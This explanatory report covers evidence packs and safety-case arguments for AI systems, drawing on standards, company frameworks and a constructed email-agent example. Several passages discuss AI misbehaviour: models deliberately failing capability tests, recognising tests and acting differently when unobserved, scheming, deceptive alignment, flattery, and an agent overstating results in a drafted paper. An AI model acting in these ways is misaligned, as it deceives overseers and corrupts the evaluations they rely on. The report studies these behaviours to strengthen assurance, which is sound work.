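ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management system standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Suppliers like to display certificates for it. A certificate is some evidence that the supplier has procedures for assessing risks and keeping documents, but it is very weak evidence about any one system. For example, it could not show whether a person approved the office agent's emails in March. European bodies are writing a separate quality management standard, prEN 18286, for the AI Act.

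Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundation, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects it to Article 12 and provides the presumption of conformity. The contents list in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows that the European draft groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazardous situations, detecting substantial modifications and helping deployers monitor the system.

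The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date of the European edition. That would leave providers less than six months before the Annex III duties begin, which is a short time to rebuild a logging system.

The two NIST documents are voluntary. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides a template with eight main fields for describing a model. Only one field is mandatory, and it must identify the model in enough detail for a reader to tell whether a given model is the one described. Evidence about the model's quality is optional, so a document could conform to the basic template without reporting any test results. The template comes with a more detailed default profile, which organisations may replace with their own.

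NIST leaves out whole systems because it considers the practice of documenting them less mature. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, objected that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. The group is clearly right about the risk for agents, but it is harder to say whether there is enough good practice yet to standardise.

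NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers whole systems, including agents, and offers a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own objectives. This could help a firm plan its evidence, but an outside reviewer would still have to ask whether the firm chose the right objectives.

### What the companies ask of themselves

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers risks of severe harm, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI follows the Code closely in documenting, for each model, why it accepts the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold.

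The company decides at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A report's age does not show whether anyone has looked at it since it was written, so a reviewer with an old report should check which of these conditions applied.

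OpenAI is less definite about what evidence would settle whether a risk is acceptable. Its evaluations measure proxies for dangerous capabilities, and it decides through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An outsider cannot tell from this which result would have changed the decision. This flexibility has some value, though, because a rigid rule based on test scores might have let some models through with fewer safeguards. OpenAI treats the results of one-time capability tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

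In its public framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI may well meet that requirement for every model, but readers would need the Model Report or the system card to find out.

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, introduced regular risk reports, which the company planned to publish every three to six months. In certain circumstances, the policy also requires external reviewers to examine a report with few or no redactions. The reports give outsiders something specific to dispute, and reviewers have already disputed parts of one.

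Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly calls for safety cases. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, and before some large internal deployments. The company's own governance bodies decide whether the case is adequate, though the company voluntarily let outsiders examine its case on scheming.

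All three companies can rewrite these policies, but SB 53 requires large developers to publish material changes and the reasons for them. OpenAI promises to do so within 30 days.

### From a legal requirement to a file in the pack

None of these instruments provides a finished claim for an evidence pack. Somebody has to translate the requirement into a claim, and the following example shows how much the translation can change it. Suppose that in January 2028 the firm's office agent summarises job applications and emails each summary, with the original application attached, to an outside recruiter, and that Annex III covers this use.

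| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Article 12: the logs must support the deployer in monitoring the system's operation |
| Claim | The agent's log recorded every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 January 2028, with the correct recipient and file |
| Records and writers | The agent's log, which the agent writes, and the delivery log, which the mail gateway writes |
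| Decision rule | Every delivery matches an entry in the agent's log, and every entry matches a delivery |
| Pack item | Both logs, the script that compares them and a list of every mismatch, filed under this claim |

The claim is stricter than the requirement. Article 12 concerns what the system can record, so the provider might satisfy it with a design document and a successful test of the logging function. Suppose the gateway shows that the agent sent 412 such emails in January, but the agent's log has only 409. The system has a logging function, and the provider may have been right to declare that it conforms. The claim is still false, and a rejected applicant's lawyer may want to see the three emails missing from the log.

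### Do the rules leave too much open?

Zhao complains that Article 12 requires records to exist without specifying which of them would settle a particular claim. The January example supports this, because Article 12 calls for events "relevant" to certain purposes but does not list the gateway's log or any other record outside the agent's control. SB 53 has a similar problem, since the company both writes the framework and decides what evidence to summarise.

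Parts of EU law are much more specific. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, Article 12 requires the log to record at least the start and end times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, and a reviewer could use the log to check whether two people did. Lawmakers can evidently specify the records when they know in advance how a system will be used and what claim the records must support.

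The standards may also narrow the gap, but Zhao could not read either of the two most likely to do so, ISO/IEC 24970 and prEN 18229-1. Judging by its headings, the European draft will cover how providers should choose which events to log. This would help, but a firm could log all the right kinds of event and still not know which entries would prove that a person approved an email.

There are good reasons to leave the choice of records open. A list that suits a recruitment tool would be useless for a medical scanner, and NIST gives the variety of AI uses as its reason for a flexible method. AI also changes quickly, and Singer and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies. A fixed list might lead companies to collect the listed records with little thought about what could go wrong, which is the "paper safety" that Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod case. More logging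 also means more surveillance. A second record of every email contains personal information about senders and recipients, so Zhao would limit it to the fields that the decision rule needs.

These arguments count against having a legislature choose the records, but much less against requiring each company to name, in advance, the record that would settle each of its claims and who writes it. Zhao proposes a similar rule for standards, under which each deployment would name a second source of records, such as a mail gateway, for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two sets of records. Companies could still choose their records, and reviewers would know what to ask for. The burden would be heaviest for small firms, since one that gets its agent and its email from the same supplier may have no independent second source to name.

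## The argument that joins evidence to a claim

A firm that names the right record for every claim still has to explain how those records and claims support the top-level claim, which is the statement its clients care about. The explanation has to cover each step from a log file or test result up to that statement.

### Dividing a claim into parts

Most top-level claims are too broad for any single piece of evidence to support, so authors divide them. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) analysed real cases and derived a set of standard steps for claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) cases. One of these steps, decomposition, replaces a claim with several smaller ones. It needs an extra premise, called the side-warrant, that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. People easily leave this premise out because it tends to seem obvious.

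The table shows four ways to divide the claim that the constructed document agent does not leak client information.

| Divide by | Smaller claims | Side-warrant | How the side-warrant could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model, the authorization server and the mail gateway each work as specified | These are all the components, and if each one works, the agent as a whole does not leak | The folder holds two clients' files, and the agent accurately summarises both in one email |
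| Hazard | The firm has controlled each listed hazard, such as a wrong recipient or a wrong attachment | The list is complete, and the hazards are no worse in combination | Nobody listed the tracked changes left in a document |
| Stage of life | The agent is safe at set-up, in daily use, after updates and at retirement | The stages leave no gaps, and nothing done at one stage undermines another | The vendor changes the model between the final test and the launch |
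| Setting | The agent is safe when it writes to staff, clients and suppliers | Nobody uses the agent in any other setting | Staff start using it to answer journalists |

Dividing by component also requires evidence about each component, and a firm that buys its model may have little evidence about it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through a fictional robotics company's decision to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from being able to build on a safety case for the model, but that frontier developers do not supply one.

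Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because the steps in developing a model affect each other. Their objection is to a missing side-warrant. An author can still divide a case by life-cycle stage, but the side-warrant has to explain how a decision at one stage changes the risks at the next.

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose a stricter form of CAE in which every step should eventually be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims and the side-warrant (their "side claim") are true, the larger claim must be true. An author who lists three hazards therefore has to give evidence that there are only three. Nobody can do this early in a project, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder premise, "something missing here", to show a reviewer exactly where the argument is weak.

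Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that deduction is rarely enough for AI, because much of what people know about a model comes from testing it. They would combine deduction with statistics, comparison with similar systems and generalising from tests. The two positions are closer than they look, because an author can write "the tests resemble real use" as a premise, which makes the step deductive, and then argue about whether the premise is true. The uncertainty is the same either way, but a reviewer can find it more easily when it is stated as a separate premise.

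### Theories: reusable reasons to trust a kind of evidence

The step from a test result to a claim is easy to rush. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) splits it in two, with a "measured claim" about what the evidence is and a "useful claim" about what it means.

Their earlier paper shows why this helps. A test report shows that a system passed a certain number of tests, and an analyst concludes that the system is reliable. But almost any system will eventually pass that many tests if nobody counts the failures. The measured claim should therefore be that the system passed them in succession, without a failure. The analyst then needs a reason to think that an unbroken run of passes implies a low failure rate.

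Assurance 2.0 calls such a reason a theory. A theory is a self-contained account of a method, such as statistical testing, with an argument for why the method works and the conditions for using it. Experts review the theory once, and later cases refer to it with their own numbers filled in.

Suppose the document agent completes 299 test tasks in a row without choosing a wrong recipient. If its true error rate were 1% or more, the chance of such a run would be at most 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, provided that:

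- the firm drew the tasks at random from the same mix as the agent's real work
- one run did not affect another
- whoever checked the results would have noticed a wrong recipient
- the firm tested the same version that it uses.

Doing the calculation is easier than showing that its conditions hold. If an employee picked 299 simple tasks by hand, the first condition fails and the 1% figure means very little, even though the calculation is correct.

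Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish theories in place of guidelines. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) similarly recommends, as a rule of thumb, using established theories where they exist. This approach would save reviewers a lot of work, since they could concentrate on whether a theory's conditions hold. It suits statistical testing, which some nuclear safety cases already use, better than it suits much AI testing. Lee and colleagues point out that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, lacks standard methods and that its results are hard to reproduce. The conditions under which a method works are difficult to write down when every team applies it differently.

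Authors also rely on unstated theories. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind's case cited no external theories but depended on several implicit ones, which the reviewers had to identify before they could test them.

### Three arguments that a system will not cause serious harm

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and classified the arguments in them. For serious harm, the main options are to argue that the system cannot cause it, that safeguards prevent it, or that the system will not cause it. Lee and colleagues put inability and refusal in one category because both depend on the model itself. Separating them is more useful to a reviewer because the two arguments fail for different reasons.

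The argument that the system cannot cause the harm needs four premises:

1. Causing the harm requires a particular ability.
2. A system with that ability would pass certain tests.
3. The system failed those tests, even though the testers tried to get its best performance.
4. Nobody will give it the ability while the claim lasts, for instance through further training or new tools.

The second premise is usually the weakest. A model may fail because the testers wrote poor instructions or left out a tool it needed, and a sufficiently capable model might fail on purpose. The argument also tends not to hold for long, since a developer's next model may well pass.

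An argument from safeguards accepts that the system could cause the harm. Its premises are:

1. Every route to the harm passes through at least one safeguard.
2. Each safeguard stops a known share of attempts, including determined ones.
3. The safeguards do not tend to miss the same attempts.
4. The safeguards stay in place, and nobody steals the model to run it without them.

When a case relies on several layers of safeguards, the third premise is the most worrying. If two safeguards each miss 10% of attempts, only 1% get past both when their failures are unrelated, but 10% do when both miss the same attempts. A developer who tests each safeguard separately cannot tell which figure is right.

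To argue that the system will not cause the harm, a developer has to show that:

1. The system had opportunities to cause the harm in tests and did not take them.
2. The tests resembled the situations it will meet in use.
3. It behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
4. Later updates will not change this behaviour.

The third premise is weakest here because a test cannot directly show what a system does outside tests. In their own example, Lee and colleagues say that training makes a model refuse "across tested scenarios", which leaves open what it does in others. If a filter outside the model does the refusing, they treat the argument as one about safeguards.

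Even a good result may leave some risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used training to reduce scheming from over 10% to under 1%. The developer would still have to accept the remaining risk or add safeguards. And if the model had learned to recognise the tests, the measured rate could have fallen further than the real one.

Lee and colleagues also describe a less direct argument, that the system follows the company's safety framework and that "no system that follows this framework poses unacceptable risks". The argument depends almost entirely on the second premise, but a compliance audit, such as the one Illinois will require, checks only the first.

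### An argument for the document agent

In the constructed case, the firm wants to show that between 1 and 31 March 2026 its document agent disclosed no client information to any outsider not entitled to it. The firm's argument has four smaller claims, each with an evidence slot, a place for evidence the firm still has to supply.

| Smaller claim | Evidence slot |
|---|---|
| A. The agent could send data only through the mail gateway | Exports of its permissions on 1 and 31 March, with a log of every change between them |
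| B. Every email with an attachment that it sent to an outside address complied with version 3 of policy P-7 | The gateway's delivery log and the authorization server's grant log |
| C. Approvers allowed no attachment that the recipient was not entitled to see | A second qualified person's review of the grants |
| D. Nothing else in those emails, such as the subject line or the body, disclosed client information to someone not entitled to it | Readers' findings on the text of the emails |

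The side-warrant is that data sent through the gateway reaches an outsider only if the email has an outside address. B and C cover the attachments in such an email, and D covers everything else in it.

This reasoning fails if an outside contractor belongs to one of the firm's internal mailing lists, because the agent can then send a summary to an internal address and the contractor will receive it. The top claim could be false even though all four smaller claims are true. The side-warrant therefore needs its own evidence slot, covering the members of every list and any automatic forwarding rules.

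The top claim is that the agent disclosed nothing, so a sample of emails cannot establish C or D. If the agent sent 900 emails to outside addresses in March and each takes two minutes to read, one person could read them all in 30 hours. That may be less work than arguing about a sample. If there were too many emails to read, the firm would have to weaken the claim, stating only that the rate of disclosure was below some maximum. A high catch rate for planted attachments would not establish C either, because approvers could still have missed a real one in March.

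The email sent to a press address on 6 March without a grant makes B false. The top claim may still be true, because the attachment might have been a press release. But the argument no longer supports it, so the firm has to examine the attachment and revise the case.

### An AI reviewer with no right answers to check against

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, so a firm cannot measure how often its system is wrong. Lee and colleagues work through such a case. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract separately and then settle their differences. In a pilot, an AI system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. The developers gave it the bid and the scoring rules but did not train it on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

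Tenders have no correct scores, so the case compares the AI-assisted process with the human one. Its top claim is that the AI-assisted process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable". Pairs of reviewers assessed 200 synthetic tenders. Pairs of two humans were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and pairs of one human and the AI were inconsistent 2.8% of the time. The researchers had set a limit of 5% and report that the AI-human rate was below it with 95% confidence. They conclude that the government can safely adopt the system alongside human reviewers or as a partial replacement for them.

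The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that replacing one human with this AI system did not noticeably increase disagreement on synthetic tenders like these. It gives little reason to think the AI made things better, since a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender in 200.

The 5% limit is also unclear. The case first defines the marginal risk as the difference between the two rates, −0.2 points, but then uses the same symbol for the 2.8% rate and compares that with the limit. The system passes if 5% is the highest acceptable rate of inconsistency. It also passes if 5% is the largest acceptable increase, but so would a system with 8% inconsistency, which few people would call "no worse" than 3%.

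Agreement is also poor evidence of good decisions. A human and an AI that both prefer well-written bids will agree, and may both favour the wrong supplier. One reason to have two reviewers is that each may notice what the other missed, so less disagreement could be a bad sign. Agreement is even weaker evidence if the human sees the AI's assessment before scoring, because people may go along with it.

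The claim that the process is fair and safe needs other evidence. The researchers say they measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but they give figures only for inconsistency. Testers could plant faults in some bids, such as a missing mandatory document, so that at least part of the assessment has a right answer. They could also change only the supplier's name and see whether the score changes. They would still need to test real tenders, and repeat the work when the vendor updates the model.

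A comparison also assumes that the old process was good enough. Lee and colleagues do not argue for this because procurement policy already accepts human review. That is reasonable for a department that has to follow the policy, but an outsider may want to know how often human reviewers made mistakes. In their own literature review, Lee and colleagues complain that comparative claims often come with too little information about how well anyone had checked the baseline.

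### The missing hazard analysis

Feakins and colleagues think many AI safety cases have copied the form of older safety cases without the safety work that supported them. In traditional safety engineering, the argument comes late. Engineers first define the system and its setting, then identify hazards (potential sources of harm). They estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each hazard would be, try to remove the hazard or reduce the risk, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The safety case then explains and justifies this work, which continues until the system is retired.

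Advocates of AI safety cases cite the method's record in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record does not support AI safety cases that leave out the methods those industries used. They also warn that leaving those methods out could lead to Haddon-Cave's "paper safety", although they accept that the AI cases contain rigorous testing.

They illustrate the alternative with a model that could help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The hazard comes partly from the training data, which the developer cannot clean completely. Training the model to refuse helps but is imperfect, so the developer adds another layer of protection, and a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk. That person also has to consider problems the solution creates. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more likely to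 flatter its users, which a test of the finished model for dangerous knowledge could easily miss.

Their own example has a gap, however. They argue that a frontier model will not lead to catastrophe by examining two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developer's aims). They say that these are two of many, so the side-warrant that the list is complete is false. An incomplete list is acceptable in an illustration, but completing it is the hardest part of the task, and they acknowledge that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier developer should list.

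Lee and colleagues took an opposing view in January 2026, two months before this critique. They think it is infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system before it operates, because developers discover new capabilities and risks only through testing that resembles real use. They would limit where the system operates, keep testing, and add each new hazard to the case with an explanation and a remedy.

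This is a good reason not to claim that the first list of hazards is complete, but it is still worth starting with one. Feakins and colleagues themselves describe hazard analysis as a repeated process. Hazard analysis is also much easier for a system with a narrow job than for a general-purpose model. The firm with the document agent doesn't need to predict everything its model might learn to do before asking how client information could get outside the firm, and whoever manages its mailing lists could probably have told it about the contractor.

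Barrett and colleagues offer modest support for doing this work early. In their exercise with the fictional robotics company, examining the safety argument led them to change the system and the decision as well as the document. Because they ran the exercise to try out their own method, it shows only that a safety case can influence a design, not how often one does so in a real company with a launch date.

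## What goes into an evidence pack and how it is indexed

A reviewer needs the material behind an argument to check it. A good evidence pack lets them answer the following questions without going back to the firm.

| Item | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| System description | Which model, prompts, tools, permissions and policy made up the system, in which versions, and when did any of them change? |
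| Claims register | What exactly does the firm claim, and what would count against it? |
| Argument | Why would this evidence support those claims? |
| Test protocols | What did the testers plan to do, and what did they decide in advance to count as a failure? |
| Run records | What did the system do on each task? |
| Exclusions and deviations | Which runs did the firm leave out, and where did the testers depart from the plan? |
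| Analysis code | How did the firm get from the run records to its totals? |
| Incident records | What went wrong in use, and what did the firm do about it? |
| Known doubts | Where does the firm itself think the case is weak? |
| Redaction list | What did the firm remove, and which claims does that affect? |
| Sign-offs | Who checked which part, and who accepted the remaining risk? |

Exclusions are easy to leave out of an evidence pack, and they can change the result. Suppose the testers ran the constructed document agent 310 times, dropped 11 runs because the mail server timed out, and reported the other 299, none of which had a wrong recipient. If the agent had chosen a wrong recipient in just one of the 11, the firm could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1.5%, rather than 1%. Dropping the runs may have been reasonable, but the reviewer needs a list of them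 to judge.

Analysis code lets a reviewer check the arithmetic but not the data behind it. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of an AI product called Praxa, gives the example of a claimed reduction in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. Anyone can verify the percentage from two documented counts, but the result still depends on whether the counts are accurate and measure what the reader thinks they measure.

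Sign-offs should specify what each person checked. In its guide to safety cases, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also expects authors to disclose where they used AI, for instance to draft text or compile arguments. The same rule would suit an evidence pack, since a reviewer will want to know whether a person read each file before assigning it to a claim.

### Product, process and organisation

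Product evidence, such as the document agent's delivery log, records what the system did. Process evidence covers how the firm built, tested and changed the system. Organisational evidence covers who is responsible for the agent, what training the approvers had, and whether anyone has the authority to switch it off.

The pack should label evidence about the process and evidence about the product separately, because a firm can have an excellent procedure for testing updates and still release one that sends files to the wrong people. But process evidence does help a reviewer decide how far to trust product evidence. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, a company's own information is more reliable when its controls over that information are effective. For example, the mail gateway's log is more believable if only two administrators can alter it, but the reviewer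 still needs the log itself to find out where March's emails went.

### The index

The index links each claim to numbered items of evidence and lists each item's file, hash, author, date, system version and limits.

In the constructed case, the firm's claims A to D concern March 2026. Suppose the agent sent 900 emails to outside addresses that month, 400 of them with attachments, and the firm updated the agent from version 2.1 to 2.2 on 17 March. Part of the index might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes.

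| Item | Claim | File and hash | Author and date | Agent version | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-01 | A: the agent could send data only through the mail gateway | permissions-31mar.json, 4be1… | IT department, 31 March | 2.2 | Settings on one day only |
| E-02 | B: every email with an attachment complied with policy P-7 | delivery-log.csv, 90c7… | Mail gateway, exported 1 April | 2.1 and 2.2 | Leaves out the text of the emails |
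| E-03 | B (contradicts it) | grant-log.csv, d35a… | Authorization server, exported 1 April | 2.1 and 2.2 | No evidence of what approvers understood |
| E-04 | C: approvers allowed no attachment that the recipient was not entitled to see | grant-review.xlsx, 17fe… | Compliance officer, 20 April | 2.1 and 2.2 | The officer could see the original decisions |
| E-05 | D: nothing else in the emails disclosed client information | text-review.xlsx, a802… | Two legal staff, 24 April | 2.1 and 2.2 | One reader per email; nobody measured how often readers miss a disclosure |

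A reviewer can find problems here before opening any files. E-01 covers only version 2.2, so claim A has no support for the first half of March until the firm adds an earlier export and the change log. The compliance officer behind E-04 had seen the original approvers' decisions and may have gone along with them.

E-03 has no grant for the email to a press address on 6 March, which makes claim B false, but it still belongs in the index. Auditors count information as evidence whether it supports or contradicts a company's statements. If a firm indexes only the favourable items, the reviewer has to find the others and may wonder what else is missing.

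Giving each claim a status also helps. The Praxa audit uses six labels, including "verified", "preliminary" and "rejected". A hurried reader could easily mistake its "not established" label, which describes the limits of the audit, for a finding that the product lacks the ability in question.

A reviewer may still have to search for the relevant value if an index entry points to a file with 900 rows. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes linking a claim to the exact row and value it relies on. In the paper's example, an AI agent drafts a paper that credits its method with a gain of 4.2 percentage points in accuracy, although the logged results support only a lower figure or no gain at all. With the link, a reviewer can list the claims that failed a check and go straight to the numbers behind them, without reading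 every call to the model.

Software can create some of these links automatically. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a graph that traces an agent's final claims back to its files and commands. The graph has separate labels for evidence that "informs" a later step and evidence that "supports" a claim. This distinction matters because an agent can read a file just before reaching a conclusion that the file does not support.

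Automatic collection can also miss evidence. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), human reviewers examined 20 selected records from AI research agents and could recover evidence from outside the automated bundle. A gap in the pack may therefore mean only that a person or script left out a file, so the reviewer should ask for it before concluding that it doesn't exist.

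### Three published designs

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes requiring a machine-readable licence, backed by an "Audit Package", for every high-risk deployment. The package contains the policy version, a description of the deployment, a list of all the evidence, the test results, scores on five dimensions, the decision, and hashes of all the components. Before any scoring, software checks that every required type of evidence is present, correctly hashed and internally consistent.

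The list is clear, and the hashes would make later changes easy to detect. But the list has no separate place for the argument or for known doubts, so a reviewer would get the scores without the firm's account of where they might be wrong. Saparning also overstates what hashes can do by claiming that a mismatch would expose a fake audit. If a firm forges a report before hashing it, the hashes will match. The design has had no reported trial.

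*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains more carefully what each part of a package lets a reader do. It presents a way to tie an agent's statements to its sources and actions, and describes the package behind the paper's experiments. A manifest with hashes establishes which run the results came from. A small example with two events lets anyone replay the checks on one complete case. To recompute a total, a reader needs the raw record of every case, and to reconstruct the whole experiment they also need the exact data and the software that loads it.

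Their package maps each claim to the files it requires and shows what is available. For the main test, on 128 records, the map lists the totals as reported but the full data as external, so a reader can replay the two-event example but cannot recompute the main result from the package alone. This is a weakness, though the map makes it obvious. The document agent's firm could mislead a reviewer in the same way by supplying a demonstration in which its script correctly matches one email to one grant. This would show that the script can work, but the reviewer needs both full logs to check whether all 400 emails match.

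Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, start from the people involved. Their prototype has four materials:

- a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life
- interview questions for each role, from leaders to the people affected by the system
- a "maturity matrix" that grades both the process and its outcomes, from "lagging" to "industry-leading"
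- a template for the final report, which includes an overall rating.

The assessor also collects the data, source code, models and documentation. Grading process and outcomes separately is a good idea, because a team may think hard about how a tool will fit into people's work and still build one that doesn't.

The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees after the firm had retired it. The other was a tool for allocating housing assistance that a public agency was still testing, and they interviewed seven people there, including three end users. They also gave six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance a ten-minute presentation and asked for their opinions.

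The interviews turned up problems. One employee said the team behind the tagging tool had ended up "building something that no one was asking for". An end user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected the people it was meant to help, but had no way to find out. Staff turnover had left gaps in both teams' knowledge, which is a good reason to record decisions and the thinking behind them as they are made.

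However, Kim and colleagues tested only the interviews and the grading of the process. They collected no data, performance results or documentation in either pilot, and that is the part that most resembles an evidence pack. They also ran the pilots themselves, used the first one to help design the maturity matrix, and interviewed nobody from the affected communities. PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsored the centre that helped fund the work. Kim and colleagues fairly describe their evidence as exploratory. One of their experts could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance.

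### Do the records answer the question?

Saparning's check for the required types of evidence could pass a pack that fails to answer the reviewer's question. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring how often simple checks make this mistake. It has 64 synthetic cases, each with a decision by an AI agent and a set of records in one of eight formats, such as a signed log or a graph of the agent's steps.

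The questions concern who acted, on whose authority, what the agent did, which policy applied, what the decision was based on, which data or tools the agent touched, which versions were running, and how strongly the records verify all this. The records are complete in eight of the 64 cases. In the other 56, Solozobov's software removed something, such as the approval or the policy, or made the records disagree about who acted. Records count as sufficient only if they establish everything the question requires.

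The overclaim rate is the share of all cases in which a method declares the records sufficient when they are not.

| Method | Declared sufficient | Wrongly declared sufficient | Overclaim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trace of the decision? | 56 of 64 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a file in a valid format? | 56 of 64 | 48 | 75% |
| Is there a ledger entry or similar signed record? | 40 of 64 | 32 | 50% |
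| Are four familiar types of document all present? | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
| Do the records pass the validator for their format? | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |
| Solozobov's scorer, which checks each property | 8 of 64 | 0 | 0% |

The 75% overclaim rate is high partly because Solozobov deliberately made most of the cases insufficient. Declaring all 64 sufficient would give a rate of 87.5%. The same crude check would produce a much lower rate at a firm that usually keeps complete records. Still, the result shows the risk of approving a supplier just because it "has logs".

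The document checklist made no mistakes in either direction on these 64 cases, so the benchmark does not support Solozobov's warning that a complete checklist can miss the policy or approval behind a decision. Real packs may be harder, since a firm can easily have all four types of document and still lack the approval that matters.

Solozobov's own scorer also gave the correct overall result in every case, but it was right about individual properties only 56.25% of the time. It was right about what the agent had requested, been allowed to do and done in 16 of 64 cases. It detected that something was missing but did not reliably identify what, and a reviewer needs to know that to ask for it. The correct answers came from fixed rules, with no human judges, so the benchmark cannot measure how often people would agree with those answers or how common these gaps are in practice.

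### A complete pack that misses the point

The document agent's pack could pass every check of this kind, with all eleven items present, matching hashes and the right signatures, and still not support claim D, that nothing else in the emails disclosed client information. Suppose the firm has filed only the gateway's delivery log under that claim. The log lists recipients and attachments but not the text of the emails, so the entry for an email that revealed a client's merger plans would look the same as one for a harmless email.

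Auditors would call this log reliable but irrelevant. The PCAOB standard requires evidence to be both reliable and relevant, and relevance depends partly on whether the test addresses the claim directly, when the test took place and how detailed the information is. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so adding the logs for April and May would make the pack longer without supporting claim D.

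One test for every row of the index is whether the item would look different if the claim were false. The delivery log passes for claim B, because a reviewer comparing the logs would notice an email without a grant. It fails for claim D. The readers' findings in E-05 pass, provided the readers could spot a disclosure.

Hu and colleagues measured a version of this problem with 384 pairs of claims and cited passages. Two people independently judged whether each passage supported its claim, and a third settled disagreements. A check that the record was valid accepted about 94% of the unsupported claims. A filter that also compared words, numbers, names and dates and looked for contradictions accepted 7% of them, but it rejected about 15% of the supported claims. Such a filter could help a reviewer decide what to read first, but it would be unwise to use it as a substitute for reading the passages.

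Evidence can also be relevant to one decision and not to another. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. The first introduced the AI through a randomised rollout and recorded when clinicians overruled it, while the second has only the accuracy figure. Both could compile an evidence pack on accuracy, but only the first has good evidence on whether the AI improves on the previous standard of care, which a hospital board would want to know when deciding whether to keep it.

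### How much to include

Records are easier to store than to read. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trace and receipt for one run took up about 13 kilobytes. They ran each of several versions of an agent 7,650 times, so the records for one version come to roughly 100 megabytes. No reviewer is going to read that many traces, but a computer could recheck all of the records in about ten seconds at the reported speeds. Running the agent again on every task, one after another, would take about 36 hours.

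The firm can keep the full records available and give the reviewer a short index along with the material for the most important claims. The reviewer should choose which other records to open, because the firm may pick the runs that went well, even without meaning to.

Privacy is a better reason than size to leave material out of the pack. A complete set of the document agent's emails would contain the client secrets the agent is supposed to protect. Hu and colleagues recommend storing only the passages needed for the audit, restricting access to raw traces and limiting how long they are kept. Once the firm deletes a record, though, nobody can use it to recheck the claim, so the index should include the deletion date.

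Even a hash can reveal information. If a firm publishes the hashes of its agent's email attachments, a competitor with a copy of a contract can compute the contract's hash, find it in the list and learn that the firm emailed the document to someone.

Redaction can also remove information the reviewer needs. If the firm blacks out every client's name, the reviewer cannot tell whether recipients were entitled to what they received. The firm could instead replace each name with a consistent code, such as "Client 14", in both the emails and the list of who may see what. This would hide the names but still allow the check. The redaction list should explain the codes and identify who holds the key.

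The software that exports the pack can leak information too. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that bundles their records for auditors. The recorder blocks the export of any record containing a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another file, because following the link could copy an unredacted file into the signed bundle. It also labels each bundle as verifiable on its own, dependent on a witness, or incomplete. An earlier version of the recorder's server reported tampered bundles as valid, so it is safer for reviewers to check the hashes with their own software.

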